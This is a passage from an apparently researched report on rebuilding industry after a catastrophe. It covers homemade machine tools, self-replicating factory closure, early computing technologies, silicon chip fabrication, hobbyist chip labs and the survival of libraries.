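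The furnace melted scrap aluminium, which melts at only 660 °C, about half the temperature of a working blast furnace. Gingery carved wooden patterns, packed damp sand around them and poured metal into the hollow they left. He scraped the sliding surfaces by hand and used the half-built lathe to bore its own tailstock, the part that supports the far end of the work. This lined up the hole with the spindle without measuring.

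The shaper pushes a single cutting point back and forth across the metal. It is slower than a milling machine, but a smith can forge and sharpen its cutter from a piece of old spring, while a milling cutter has many teeth that all need to be the right height. This is a good reason for survivors to follow Gingery's order and build the shaper before the milling machine.

He still bought steel bar, threaded rod, bolts, drill bits, belts and an electric motor. The steel bar mattered most because it came from the mill fairly straight and smooth, which saved a lot of scraping. His workshop shows that machine tools can be made from scrap by hand if steelworks and motor factories have already supplied the bar and the motor.

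Many hobbyists have built the lathe, though fewer have completed the whole series. Their machines show that a patient amateur can build a working lathe from written instructions. They are weaker evidence of how often amateurs succeed, since people who give up rarely publish an account. Builders also often buy better bearings or heat the furnace with gas. A light aluminium lathe bends under heavy cuts, so its best use would be to make the parts for a stronger cast-iron one.

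### The Global Village Construction Set

Open Source Ecology is a project based on a farm in Missouri. Its founder, the physicist Marcin Jakubowski, wants to publish free designs for all the machines that a small modern community needs. He introduced this collection, the Global Village Construction Set, in 2008 with 40 technologies and had expanded it to 50 by the end of 2010, according to Open Source Ecology's *Celebrating a Decade of the Global Village Construction Set in 2018* (2018). The list includes a house, a tractor, a brick press, a wind turbine, a bakery oven, an induction furnace for melting metal, and a "multimachine" that combines a lathe, a mill and a drill.

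Progress has been far slower than planned. P2P Foundation's *Open Source Ecology* records that in 2011 Jakubowski aimed to finish all 50 machines, with three prototypes of each, by the end of 2012. After Jakubowski's 2011 TED Talk, a visitor writing for Shareable found 12 working prototypes in use and 15 more in development. Open Source Ecology's *OSE Current Status* gives the latest available count, a total of 18 by April 2018.

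Open Source Ecology's *GVCS State of Completion* lists finished build guides for only five machines: the tractor, the brick press, a soil pulveriser, a 3D printer and the Power Cube, an engine unit that drives the other machines with pressurised oil. It is unclear how many copies other people have built. Tiffany Ng wrote in a 2025 profile of Jakubowski, which the trade association FPSA reposted, that enthusiasts had built more than 110 machines within a few years of the launch. Open Source Ecology lists the copies that it knows of by year and counts dozens, but it doesn't track downloads of its plans, so there may be many more.

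The brick press has the best record. Ng describes how James Slate, a Texan who worked mainly with computers, downloaded the plans and built one without contacting the project, then started a business selling the bricks. This is encouraging evidence that machine designs can be passed on in writing, at least for machines that mostly need cutting, welding and bolting.

In Open Source Ecology's *The Bigger Picture of OSE*, Jakubowski admits that the project had lost momentum by 2025. Its best year for heavy machinery had produced 12 copies. He now hopes to finish by 2028 and puts the cost at about $50 million, or $1 million a machine. According to Open Source Ecology, a first prototype costs about $10,000, engineering it for production can cost ten times as much, and developing a business around it raises the cost tenfold again. A survivors' workshop could skip developing a business but would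 still have to test its machines repeatedly.

Most of Open Source Ecology's recent effort has gone into housing. Its small solar-powered house went on sale in 2025, and the fourth version received open-hardware certification on 1 May 2026, according to OSHWA's *Seed Eco-Home* (2026). The project's *Storythking for Civilization v1*, which sets out plans for 2026, still lists induction furnaces, steel-rolling equipment and computer-controlled lathe-mills as future releases. These are the machines a workshop would most need to make more machines. The tractor is much further along, but it relies on factory-made parts. Ng reports that it costs $12,000 to build, against about $120,000 for an average commercial tractor, and that the parts are available from ordinary suppliers. After a collapse, the finished designs would be a useful guide to assembling salvage, but the project hasn't shown that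 the 50 machines could reproduce themselves.

### Closure and the parts that remain

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a set of machines can produce. Some of the most detailed studies of it concern factories in space, because anything such a factory can't make has to come by rocket. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 1980 NASA summer study whose participants designed a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon. Robots would dig up soil, extract metals, cast parts and assemble them into more machinery. The factory, which nobody has built, would produce its own weight in new equipment each year.

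Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide the problem into three questions: whether the machines can make every kind of part they contain, whether they can make enough of each, and whether they can make them fast enough. Filling one gap may create others. A factory that can't make ball bearings can add a bearing grinder, but then it must also make the grinder's parts. If each part added to the list of parts to make requires one or more new parts on average, the list never ends. If each requires half a new part on average, a list of 1,000 grows by 500, then 250, and so on, levelling off at 2,000.

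Earlier studies of space manufacturing found that factories could make 90 to 96% of what they needed. Participants in a NASA study called the remainder "vitamin parts", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They advised designers to consider importing the last 5 to 10% of materials, because the effort rises steeply as a factory approaches full self-sufficiency. In their calculations, 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product supplied over 90% of the materials. Supplying all of them took 45 kilograms for a factory made from 18 chemical elements, but 2,984 kilograms for one made from the 84 elements used in American industry. Survivors of a catastrophe would also benefit from designs that use few different materials. A cast-iron lathe from 1900, for example, is much easier to reproduce than a computer-controlled one.

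Closure, the extent to which machines can make their own parts, can also rise over time. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) models a lunar industry that starts with machines able to make only some of their own parts. In the model, about 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over some 20 years, grows to at least 156 tonnes, and the industry ends up needing no imports.

A factory can get nearly all of its material locally, by weight, and still depend on imports. The National Space Society describes a space factory that would take about 143,000 tonnes of material from the Moon and only 4,900 from Earth, making it 97% local by weight. Of the imports, 4,200 tonnes are electrical and electronic parts, and 420 are Kapton tape, an insulating plastic film. Another 21 tonnes are dopants, the impurities that make silicon work in solar cells and chips. Dopants are only about one part in 7,000 of the total,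 but the factory's silicon electronics would be useless without them.

On Earth, the best-known experiment is RepRap, a 3D printer project that began at the University of Bath in 2005. An early RepRap could print roughly half its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The printed parts were mostly plastic brackets and fittings. The motors, circuit boards, steel rods, heated nozzle and raw plastic were bought. Its closure was therefore lower by weight than by number of parts, and lower still if the raw material is counted.

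A simple formula shows how far a stock of leftover parts would go. Suppose machines can make a share c of their own mass. Every tonne of new machinery then contains 1 − c tonnes of parts from the stock, so a stock of S tonnes supports at most:

machinery = S / (1 − c)

| Closure, c | Machinery that 10 tonnes of parts can support |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 tonnes |
| 0.80 | 50 tonnes |
| 0.90 | 100 tonnes |
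| 0.95 | 200 tonnes |
| 0.99 | 1,000 tonnes |

Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the result by five, so learning to make one more kind of part can help more than finding another warehouse of parts. But the 95% figure comes from designs on paper, and the parts that Gingery and the RepRap builders had to buy suggest that a small workshop would start well below it.

The formula also assumes that the stock contains the right mix. Suppose machinery is 3% bearings, 1% insulation and 1% electronics by weight, and the stock holds 8 tonnes of bearings, 1.8 of insulation and 0.2 of electronics. The bearings would be enough for 267 tonnes of machinery and the insulation for 180, but the electronics would run out after 20 tonnes.

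Parts from the stock also wear out. If a group of workshops has 50 tonnes of machinery and can make 95% of it by mass, the other 2.5 tonnes must come from the stock. If these parts last 15 years on average, a stock of 10 tonnes would supply four complete sets and keep the workshops running for 60 years. After that, the workshops would have to make the parts or do without them.

For machines of the kind in use around 1900, most of the difficult parts have a cruder substitute:

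| Part | Why it is hard to make | Substitute | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | Hard steel balls of nearly identical size | Bronze or soft-metal sleeves with oil | More friction, regular oiling |
| Cutting tools | Tungsten alloys or carbide | Hardened carbon steel | Slower cutting, frequent sharpening |
| Wire insulation | Heat-resistant plastics and enamels | Varnished cotton or paper | Bulkier, cooler-running motors |
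| Electronic controls | Microchips | Gears, cams and a skilled operator | More labour |
| Grinding wheels | Very hard grit that needs an electric furnace | Natural sandstone or emery | Slow, uneven grinding |

A workshop that used these substitutes would come much nearer to full closure than one that tried to copy modern equipment. The workshop would still need outside supplies of good steel, copper and castings, which a lathe can shape but can't make.

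### A minimum tool set

A workshop with the following equipment should be able to repair most simple machinery and eventually equip a second workshop. It also needs a source of power, such as a small motor or a water wheel turning a shaft.

| Equipment | Main use |
|---|---|
| Forge, anvil, hammers and tongs | Shaping steel, hardening cutters |
| Small foundry | Casting frames, wheels and bearings |
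| Files, hacksaws, scrapers, taps and dies | Hand fitting, cutting small threads |
| Three surface plates, a straightedge and a square | Checking flat, straight and square work |
| Micrometer and gauge blocks | Measuring size |
| Lathe with a lead screw and change gears | Shafts, screws, bored holes |
| Shaper | Flat faces, slots, simple gears |
| Drill press | Straight holes |
| Grinding wheel | Sharpening cutters |

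A milling machine would be the first addition to the list. It is left out because a shaper can do much of the same work with simpler cutters, and a machinist can mill small parts by clamping them to a lathe's sliding carriage. A 3D printer is left out because it depends on electronics and a supply of plastic.

The whole set might weigh about 4 tonnes, including a lathe and a shaper of a tonne each. At 95% closure, each copy would need 200 kilograms of parts that the workshop could not make itself, so a 10-tonne stock of those parts could equip 50 workshops. At 80% closure, the same stock could equip only 12. The NASA summer study concluded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. Nine items are certainly too few, because the workshop also needs mines, furnaces and farms to support it.

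If survivors could save only one machine, it should probably be a good manual lathe that can cut screws. It already has a straight bed, a true spindle and an accurate lead screw, which took the engineers of Wilkinson's and Maudslay's time decades to develop. A machinist could use it to make the screws and shafts of a shaper in the first year, instead of scraping plates and cutting trial screws. Beginners would still need to develop hand skill, such as sensing when the cutter is about to dig in, but they could learn on a working machine.

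Gauge blocks are small pieces of hardened steel or ceramic, ground to exact lengths, that cling together when pressed and slid into place. Johansson's early set had 102 blocks, which combined to give about 20,000 different lengths. A machinist can use them to check quickly whether a micrometer reads correctly or a lead screw's threads are all slightly too far apart. Solid gauges are also easy to use; Whitworth said in 1856 that his workers found it easier to work to a ten-thousandth of an inch with them than to a hundredth with the lines on a ruler.

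A workshop can produce flat surfaces and right angles without a reference, but not a particular length. Survivors without a length standard could define their own millimetre, and their new machines would work together, but their bolts and bearings might not fit anything made before the collapse. This would matter most while they still depended on salvage. A set of gauge blocks would preserve the existing standard. It weighs only a few kilograms and would last for generations if its owners kept any steel blocks oiled and used the set mainly to check other gauges. Temperature changes would cause little error when steel blocks are used to measure steel parts, because both expand by almost the same amount if they are at the same temperature.

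## Making computers again

A workshop that can cut accurate gears can make a mechanical calculator, and one that can also wind coils can make relays. Microchips would take much longer, because they need silicon purer than almost any other material people produce. Survivors would have to decide which of the computing technologies between relays and chips to build and which to skip.

### Five ways to compute

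Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, built computers first from metal plates, then from relays, vacuum tubes and finally transistors. The table compares four of his machines with the Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor.

| Technology | Machine | Main parts | Time to add two numbers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Zuse Z1, 1938 | About 30,000 metal plates | About 5 seconds | A vacuum cleaner's motor |
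| Relays | Zuse Z3, 1941 | About 2,600 relays | 0.8 seconds | 4 kW |
| Vacuum tubes | Zuse Z22, 1955 | 600 tubes | 0.6 milliseconds | Up to about 10 kW |
| Single transistors | Zuse Z23, 1961 | 2,700 transistors, 7,700 diodes | 0.3 milliseconds | 4 kW |
| Early microchip | Intel 4004, 1971 | 2,300 transistors on one chip | About 0.9 milliseconds for eight digits | Under 1 watt, without memory |

Mechanical calculation needs only brass or steel, springs and careful cutting. In the 1850s a clerk with a hand-cranked desk calculator could multiply two eight-digit numbers in about 20 seconds, which is fast enough for most bookkeeping and surveying. A programmable mechanical computer is much less attractive, because Zuse's never worked for more than a few minutes at a time.

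A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. Making one takes copper wire, soft iron, a spring and contacts that don't corrode, all of which an electrical industry can make. The Z3 used one relay for each binary digit it stored, so storing 64 numbers took more than half of its relays. Zuse's later machines had much cheaper memory, which kept over 8,000 numbers on a spinning drum with a magnetic coating. A good machine shop could probably make such a drum.

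A vacuum tube controls a current without moving parts. A hot filament gives off electrons, which cross a vacuum to a metal plate, and the voltage on a wire grid in between turns the flow up or down. Tube makers need glass, tungsten and nickel wire, very good vacuum pumps, and a metal that expands at the same rate as the glass so the seals don't crack.

Tubes also burn out. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a 1946 life test for a computer in Princeton that eventually had 3,474 tubes. Its engineers ran 80 tubes of a common type on a vibrating plate for 3,000 hours. Six failed, all within about ten days, so people rebuilding computers could weed out many bad tubes by running new ones for two weeks before use. The engineers also learned that cheap tubes from large production runs were often more reliable than expensive ones sold as long-lasting.

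A transistor does the same job as a tube in a small piece of solid crystal, with no filament to heat. Making one requires highly purified germanium or silicon, traces of other elements and very fine wire. The Z23, a transistor computer, used as much power as the relay-based Z3 and added numbers over 2,000 times as fast.

The 4004 was slower than the Z23 at adding long numbers because it handled one decimal digit at a time. But it weighed a few grams and used very little power, and nobody needed to solder its 2,300 transistors together.

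### What survivors could skip

Anyone with a textbook could avoid the early mistakes in computer design. The Z3 couldn't choose its next instruction according to a result, and engineers programmed the American computer ENIAC by moving cables and setting switches. A computer avoids both problems if it keeps its program in memory and can jump to a different instruction depending on a result. The first electronic computer to store its program this way ran in 1948, but the idea takes only a page or two to explain.

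Relay computers would rarely be worth building. The Z3 took three seconds to multiply, so it did the work of about seven clerks with desk calculators. The same relays would be more useful in telephone exchanges and motor controls.

Tubes are harder to skip, even for a society that never builds a tube computer. People would want them for radio and for the instruments a chip plant needs to amplify and measure weak currents. The plant also needs a good vacuum for depositing metal, and tube makers would already know how to produce one.

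Survivors could probably skip germanium and go straight to silicon transistors. Early manufacturers preferred germanium because it melts at 938 °C, compared with 1,414 °C for silicon. But chips depend on the tough, insulating oxide that silicon grows when heated, whereas germanium's oxide dissolves in water. Only part of what people learned from working with germanium would therefore help them make chips.

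### From sand to a chip

The usual transistor on a chip has a source, a drain and a gate. The gate sits on a thin layer of oxide above the silicon between the other two. A voltage on the gate draws charge into that silicon, and current can then flow from source to drain. Making a chip full of these takes the following steps:

1. An electric furnace heats quartz with charcoal or coke to about 2,000 °C. The carbon removes the oxygen and leaves metallurgical silicon, which is 98 to 99% pure.
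2. Ground silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride at about 300 °C to form trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C. Repeated distillation purifies it, because the compounds of boron, phosphorus and other impurities boil at different temperatures.
3. The purified vapour flows with hydrogen over a thin silicon rod at about 1,100 °C, and pure silicon builds up on the rod.
4. Workers melt this silicon in a quartz crucible, touch the surface with a small seed crystal and slowly pull it upwards. The liquid freezes onto the seed as a single large crystal.
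5. A saw slices the crystal into wafers less than a millimetre thick, and workers polish them smooth.
6. Oxygen or steam at about 1,000 °C grows a layer of oxide on each wafer.
7. Workers coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and shine light on it through a patterned mask. A developer washes away part of the film, and acid removes the oxide that this uncovers.
8. A furnace drives phosphorus or boron into the bare silicon. These dopants give the silicon extra electrons or leave it short of them, and either change makes it conduct better.
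9. After more rounds of oxide, patterning and doping, aluminium vapour coats the wafer in a vacuum. A last round of patterning turns the aluminium into wiring.
10. Workers test every chip with fine probes, cut up the wafer, attach wires to the good chips and seal them in cases.

The main reactions in making pure silicon are:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

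The last reaction reverses the one before it because the temperature is higher. A factory that already had sulfuric acid could make the hydrogen chloride from common salt. Trichlorosilane catches fire easily and gives off acid fumes in damp air, so the whole still has to be airtight.

Making computers again would take very little silicon. In 1970 wafers were about 50 millimetres across and weighed between one and two grams. Even if sawing and polishing wasted half of the crystal, a kilogram would make about 350 wafers. Laboratory-sized equipment could therefore purify enough silicon.

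Testing matters because one missing step can ruin a whole batch. The first 4004s came back from Intel's factory at the end of 1970 and none of them worked. Federico Faggin, who led the design, probed a chip and found that the factory had left out a step. The next batch, a few weeks later, had only two minor faults.

### How pure and how clean

Chips with large transistors need silicon almost as pure as modern chips do. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains 5 × 10^22 atoms, and a lightly doped wafer has about 10^15 dopant atoms in the same volume, or one in 50 million. Keeping stray boron and phosphorus below a tenth of that level means allowing no more than two such atoms in a billion, so the silicon must be 99.9999998% free of them. This limit doesn't depend on transistor size. The silicon for today's most advanced chips is commonly 99.999999999% pure, which means it has about 200 times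 fewer impurities.

The cleanliness needed depends much more on the size of a chip's features. As a rule of thumb, a particle a third as wide as the chip's finest lines can cause a fault. For lines 10 micrometres (µm) wide, that is a particle of about 3 µm, the size of many bacteria. For today's most advanced chips, it is a particle of a few nanometres, about a thousand times smaller.

Friedemann's *The Fragility of Microchips* gives cleanliness and purity figures for chip plants from textbooks of 2001 and 2004, and today's limits are stricter. City air has about 5 million particles per cubic foot, while some steps in chipmaking allow only one. A person walking briskly sheds 7.5 million particles a minute. The plants used chemicals that were 99.9999% pure and gases that were 99.9999999% pure. Survivors making chips with 10 µm features could work in a filtered cabinet instead of a large clean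 room, because their wafers would be small.

Sodium would be a particular problem because it drifts through the oxide and changes the voltage at which a transistor switches. Friedemann says a single grain of salt could ruin every chip on a wafer. Until the mid-1970s, sodium held back chips whose transistors carry current as electrons. The 4004 used the other type, which is slower but tolerates sodium better, so survivors should probably start with that type.

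### Why the first chips would be small

Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall on a wafer at random and any defect ruins a chip, the yield is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

- *A* is the area of the chip in square centimetres.
- *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre.

A × D is the average number of defects on a chip, and the exponential gives the chance that a chip has none. With 5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of chips with an area of 0.1 square centimetres work, but only 0.7% of chips with an area of 1 square centimetre do. Leading plants now have about 0.1 defects per square centimetre, so 90% of their 1-square-centimetre chips would work.

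The 4004 measured about 0.12 square centimetres. At 5 defects per square centimetre, 55% of the chips would work, and a 50-millimetre wafer would yield around 75 good ones. A kilogram of crystal could then make over 20,000 processors. The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large chips, because real defects tend to cluster and several often land on the same chip.

A workshop with poor yields could still build a computer from many tiny chips, testing each before wiring it in. The guidance computer on the Apollo spacecraft used about 2,800 chips with two logic gates each. Building a computer this way would take far more soldering than using a microprocessor, but survivors could do it years before they could make a 4004.

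### What small groups have made

Sam Zeloof was still at school when he made his first chip, an amplifier with six transistors, in a garage in 2018. Hackaday's *More details on that first home made lithographically produced IC* (2018) describes a production run that used four masks and took 66 steps and twelve hours.

Zeloof's next chip, from 2021, is an array of 100 transistors with 10 µm gates. *Second IC :)* describes its silicon-gate technology as the same as that of Intel's first processor, the 4004. The new gates cut the switching voltage from over 10 volts to 1.1. He fitted 1,200 transistors on one piece of silicon, about half as many as in the 4004, but they sit in a simple grid for testing and don't form a processor.

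The yield was also low. Of 15 chips, Zeloof knew of at least one that worked completely and two more in which about 80% of the transistors worked, though he had no proper yield data. If the yield was one in 15 and each chip measures 2.4 square millimetres, the formula implies about 110 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only about one in half a million chips the size of a 4004 would work. Clustering of defects would improve those odds, but he would still need to reduce the density to about 20 defects per square centimetre for a yield of 9%.

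Zeloof also bought the most difficult materials. He paid $45 on eBay for 25 wafers that already had a thin oxide and a layer of silicon for the gates. This saved him from handling silane, a toxic and explosive gas, and the factory-made oxide stayed clean under the silicon, so he didn't need harsh cleaning acids. He got hydrofluoric acid from rust remover. Photoresist was harder to find because it can cost $8,000 a gallon and suppliers won't send it to private addresses. He spent about two weeks trying to make a type from the 1950s but didn't finish. Electropages' *Sam Zeloof’s 1000 transistor DIY chip* (2021) adds that he relied on an electron microscope and a donated machine for attaching wires.

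In 2023 Zeloof, Elio Bourcart and Alexander Hakim started Hacker Fab at Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, to publish designs for chip-making tools. According to *Hacker Fab* (Bourcart and Hakim, 2023), the laboratory had cost $70,000 by that autumn and used 4.5 kilowatts. The 12-kilowatt village stream could power two such laboratories. A run took about ten hours, half of it spent depositing metal. The founders warned that the next group's chips wouldn't work the first time, because nobody thinks to write down some of the settings that matter.

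The project's main invention is a machine that prints patterns on silicon with a modified digital projector. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) puts its cost at about $3,000, compared with at least $100,000 for a commercial equivalent. The machine draws lines as fine as 2 µm, and the Carnegie Mellon laboratory has used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with 5 µm gates. Each eight-second exposure covers about 0.6 square millimetres, so a chip the size of the 4004 would take about 20 exposures per layer.

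Survivors couldn't build this machine from new parts, because the projector contains a chip with about two million tiny mirrors. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the projector is often out of stock even in normal times. The method used for the 4004 would suit survivors better. The chip's makers cut each pattern by hand in plastic film, at hundreds of times its final size, and shrank it with a camera to make a mask.

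Hacker Fab's documentation lists seven such laboratories as of March 2026. They can build a furnace and a machine for spreading photoresist for $200 each, but the documentation recommends buying a $17,400 plasma etcher and a $15,800 test station. Progress at the newer sites has been uneven. A group in Illinois first projected a pattern onto a wafer in spring 2025 and was still developing its process a year later, according to Illinois MicroTech's *HackerFab*.

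The following table compares the most complex devices these small efforts have reported with the 4004.

| Maker | Date | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Zeloof | 2018 | Amplifier with 6 transistors |
| Zeloof | 2021 | Array of 100 transistors, 10 µm gates |
| Hacker Fab, Carnegie Mellon | By 2026 | Separate transistors, 5 µm gates |
| Hacker Fab, IIT Bombay | Mid-2026 | Diode and capacitor, with a transistor planned |
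| "Dr. Semiconductor", a YouTuber | 2026 | 20 memory cells |
| Intel | 1971 | 4004 processor, 2,300 transistors, 10 µm gates |

Electronics For You's *Students Build Semiconductor Fabrication Lab* reports that the Bombay students built their own furnace, which can hold temperatures up to 1,100 °C to within 5 degrees. Dr. Semiconductor works in a garden shed he converted into a clean room, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom*. SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home* describes the RAM he made as a five-by-four grid of cells, which would hold two and a half letters of text.

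Small groups have therefore matched the 4004's feature size, but their chips are still far less complex. None of the groups reports making its own silicon, so their work is evidence only about the second half of the process, from the wafer onwards. That evidence is encouraging, since a few students with little money made working transistors within months or a few years.

### Why present-day chips would come last

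A modern chip plant depends on suppliers that have few competitors or none. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and its newest model costs nearly $400 million. Most of the ultra-pure quartz for crucibles comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Ukraine purified about half the neon for chipmakers' lasers before Russia's invasion in 2022. Friedemann reports that Taiwan had more than 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips.

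According to Friedemann, a wafer may go through 450 processes, with several thousand individual steps, over as long as four months. If the power fails, the plant can lose every wafer in progress.

*Slowing Moore's Law* describes how much it takes to build and run a chip plant. A new plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. By 2017 the estimate for the next plant from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, was $20 billion. TSMC now employs over 80,000 people. One Intel plant in Arizona was expected to take 45,000 tons of steel and 10.5 million hours of labour. That much steel is about two years' output for a society of a million people making 20 kilograms of iron each a year. Large plants use around 60 megawatts, as much power as 5,000 village streams would supply.

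Gwern's essay argues from such figures that chip-making is fragile. It was written to show that governments could slow progress in computing by controlling a few factories, but the evidence also bears on what a catastrophe would do:

- In 1993 an explosion in Japan destroyed the source of 60% of the world's supply of a resin for chip packages. The open-market price of memory chips more than doubled within about four weeks.
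- In 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory plant dipped for less than a tenth of a second. The plant took two days to return to full operation and lost a fifth of its output for the quarter.
- In 2011 floods in Thailand hit a quarter of the world's hard-disk production. Backblaze, the storage company, didn't see prices return to their earlier level for two years.

These cases show that small disruptions can have large effects on output and prices. They are weaker evidence that the industry couldn't recover, because it recovered each time. An analyst quoted in the essay says chipmakers found plenty of substitutes for the Japanese resin within a week, and other causes prolonged the shortage. But those chipmakers had working suppliers to turn to. If a collapse stopped most suppliers at once, a surviving plant in Taiwan or Arizona would probably be useful mainly for its stocks of wafers, pumps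 and pure chemicals.

*Slowing Moore's Law* predicts that if every chip plant were destroyed, people would make chips by hand in small quantities. That would be a disaster for today's computer industry but perhaps good enough for a recovering one. In *Glass memory?*, a post to a mailing list on old computers, the hobbyist Rice (2022) takes Zeloof's work as proof that "a few hundred grand" would be enough to restart industrial production of coarse chips if people had merely scrapped the machines. If a solar storm destroyed every chip on Earth, he guesses it would take 20 or 30 years to return to today's level.

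The cost estimate seems plausible for a few simple chips in a working economy, where someone else supplies the wafers, pumps and photoresist. Twenty or thirty years to regain present-day manufacturing seems much too optimistic after a collapse. Rice himself expects food and fuel to come first, and thinks redesigning the control equipment alone could take five years or more.

His suggestion that coarse chips would be worth having is more convincing. The 4004's first customer, the Japanese company Busicom, used one in a printing calculator with nine supporting chips of three other kinds, and later used the same family in billing machines and cash registers. Similar chips could run a telephone exchange, a machine tool or a power station's controls. Survivors could then shrink their transistors gradually. In *Breaking the microchip monopoly*, leviathanch, chipforge and foshardware chose 1 µm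 for a volunteer project to develop a free chip-making process, because textbooks still cover that size well and it suits a simple workshop. In 1989 Intel used 1 µm technology to make a processor with 1.2 million transistors, which was more powerful than most jobs in a recovering economy would need. Whether anyone would build the plant would depend partly on the number of customers.

### Salvaged chips in the meantime

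The first transistor was made in 1947, and Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, came 24 years later. Survivors would know which methods had worked, but they would have fewer engineers and would have to make many more of their own supplies. A region that kept its electrical industry might make simple chips within a few decades. One that had to start again from iron and steam could easily need a century or more.

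Salvaged chips could last that long if their owners ran them cool, but most of the computers containing them wouldn't. If half of the remaining computers failed every 15 years, a quarter would be left after 30 years and about 1% after a century. After a pandemic that killed 99% of people, there would still be as many computers per person as today, provided the population hadn't grown. These figures are probably too high, because capacitors and start-up memory of the same age would tend to fail at around the same time.

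Good chips would last longer if they were moved onto new circuit boards. An electrical industry can make capacitors from metal foil and waxed paper, and can replace a simple computer's start-up memory with a hand-wired grid of diodes, each storing one binary digit. Rebuilding a board this way would work for a Z80 processor, which has 40 large pins and runs at a few million cycles a second, but not for a modern processor, which has over a thousand contacts and needs fast memory chips that would be ageing too.

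Salvaged chips would therefore probably last until new ones were made if survivors kept an electrical industry, or if there were few survivors and they stored simple chips carefully. After a longer gap, they might have to use relays and vacuum tubes for a generation or two. Those would be enough to run the first chip plant, because chipmakers in the 1960s controlled their furnaces without microchips.

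## What books, archives and stored AI models would preserve

Few survivors would know by heart how to build a lead chamber or grow a silicon crystal, so most rebuilding would start from written instructions. An enormous amount of technical writing exists, but it would be useful only if some of it survived where people could reach and read it, and if it covered how to make things without today's suppliers.

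### From surviving libraries to usable books

Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with no nuclear weapons or nuclear alliance. Books can rot in damp buildings, so her most cautious figure is 80,000 libraries, in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She thinks books and microfiche could last for centuries in such a climate. She therefore concludes that some survivors could relearn germ theory, crop rotation, and basic physics and chemistry.

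A country with a dry region may keep most of its books elsewhere. Chile has the driest desert on Earth, but most Chileans and their books are hundreds of kilometres south of it.

Most of the world's libraries belong to schools. Stephen Wyber, of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions, counts at least 430,000 public and community libraries and "millions of school libraries". A school chemistry book may explain how sulfur dioxide becomes sulfuric acid, but it won't describe the industrial plant that makes the acid.

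University libraries are more promising. IFLA counts just over 80,000 academic libraries worldwide, or about 3% of Rodriguez's total. If they make up the same share of her 80,000 dry-country libraries, those countries have about 2,500 academic libraries. The real number could easily be half that, because more than half of all academic libraries are in India, which has nuclear weapons. Egypt, which is mostly desert, has 464.

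Even a good university library may lack the books needed to rebuild industry. Recent engineering textbooks are written for readers who can order steel bar and pure chemicals, whereas a manual from 1900 is more likely to start from ore and coal. Librarians regularly discard old books that nobody borrows, and many universities now get their journals only online. Most paper made between about 1850 and the 1980s contains acid that slowly makes it brittle, and if the roof leaks, mould can ruin a room of books in one wet season.

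If only 1,250 of the dry-country libraries are academic, a tenth of those are in places dry enough to protect paper, and fire or neglect destroys half of that tenth, about 60 would remain. These shares are guesses, but 60 university libraries would probably still cover most of what people have published about basic and electrical industry. Rodriguez's conclusion therefore holds even after these large reductions.

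Distance is a more serious problem. A library 1,000 kilometres away is no help to a village until someone travels there and copies the books. After a pandemic there would be libraries in every large town, so survivors could collect the books they needed during the grace period and store them somewhere dry. They would have no computer catalogue, but they could still find books by the numbers on the spines. In the widely used Dewey system, for example, chemical technology starts at 660.

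### Harvard's plan for 250 million pages

In autumn 1945, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked its head librarian, Keyes Metcalf, how to preserve the written record of civilisation, according to the historian James Hershberg (*James Hershberg’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Conant had helped lead the American atomic bomb project. When he watched the first nuclear test that July, the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. He thought a war could destroy civilisation within 10 to 20 years, and he didn't want to repeat the loss of books that followed the fall of Rome.

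Metcalf came back a few weeks later with an estimate of 500,000 volumes averaging 500 pages, or 250 million pages. He suggested putting them on microfilm and making ten copies, which Conant wanted to bury in different places. The selection would include great literature, music, history, philosophy and economics, and Metcalf thought scientific developments might be especially important. He saw no need to keep more than a few of the thousands of books about Shakespeare or Tolstoy.

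But he advised Conant not to go ahead. The project was too big to keep secret, and the news that Harvard was preparing for the end of civilisation would upset people and might hurt its fundraising. He also thought it unnecessary, since nearly all the material would survive in libraries far from large cities, such as those at Dartmouth, Oberlin and Iowa State College. Conant apparently took the idea no further.

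Metcalf's second reason was strong in 1945, when bombs were few and relatively small. It is weaker now that a war could involve thousands of much larger ones, although most college towns would still be poor targets. After leaving Harvard, Metcalf helped build up large collections at universities in the Southern Hemisphere, including some in South Africa and Australia. These collections may be a better safeguard than buried film, because nuclear winter would probably be milder there and people nearby could maintain the buildings.

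### Dartnell's single volume

Half a million volumes would be far more than survivors could use at first. Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge: How to Rebuild Our World from Scratch* (2014) has only about 350 pages. Dartnell assumes a pandemic that kills nearly everyone but leaves most things intact. According to Long Now, he gives the basic principle of each important technology, then discusses the best way to rebuild it from salvage or from scratch. The most urgent technologies come first, and later chapters build on earlier ones.

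One of his examples of salvage, which Rodriguez quotes, is the radio sets that prisoners of war secretly made during the Second World War. They wound coils on cardboard toilet rolls and made capacitors from cigarette-packet foil and newspaper. For the part that lets current through in only one direction, they rested a pencil lead on a rusty razor blade. The earphone was harder to improvise, so they often took one from a wrecked vehicle.

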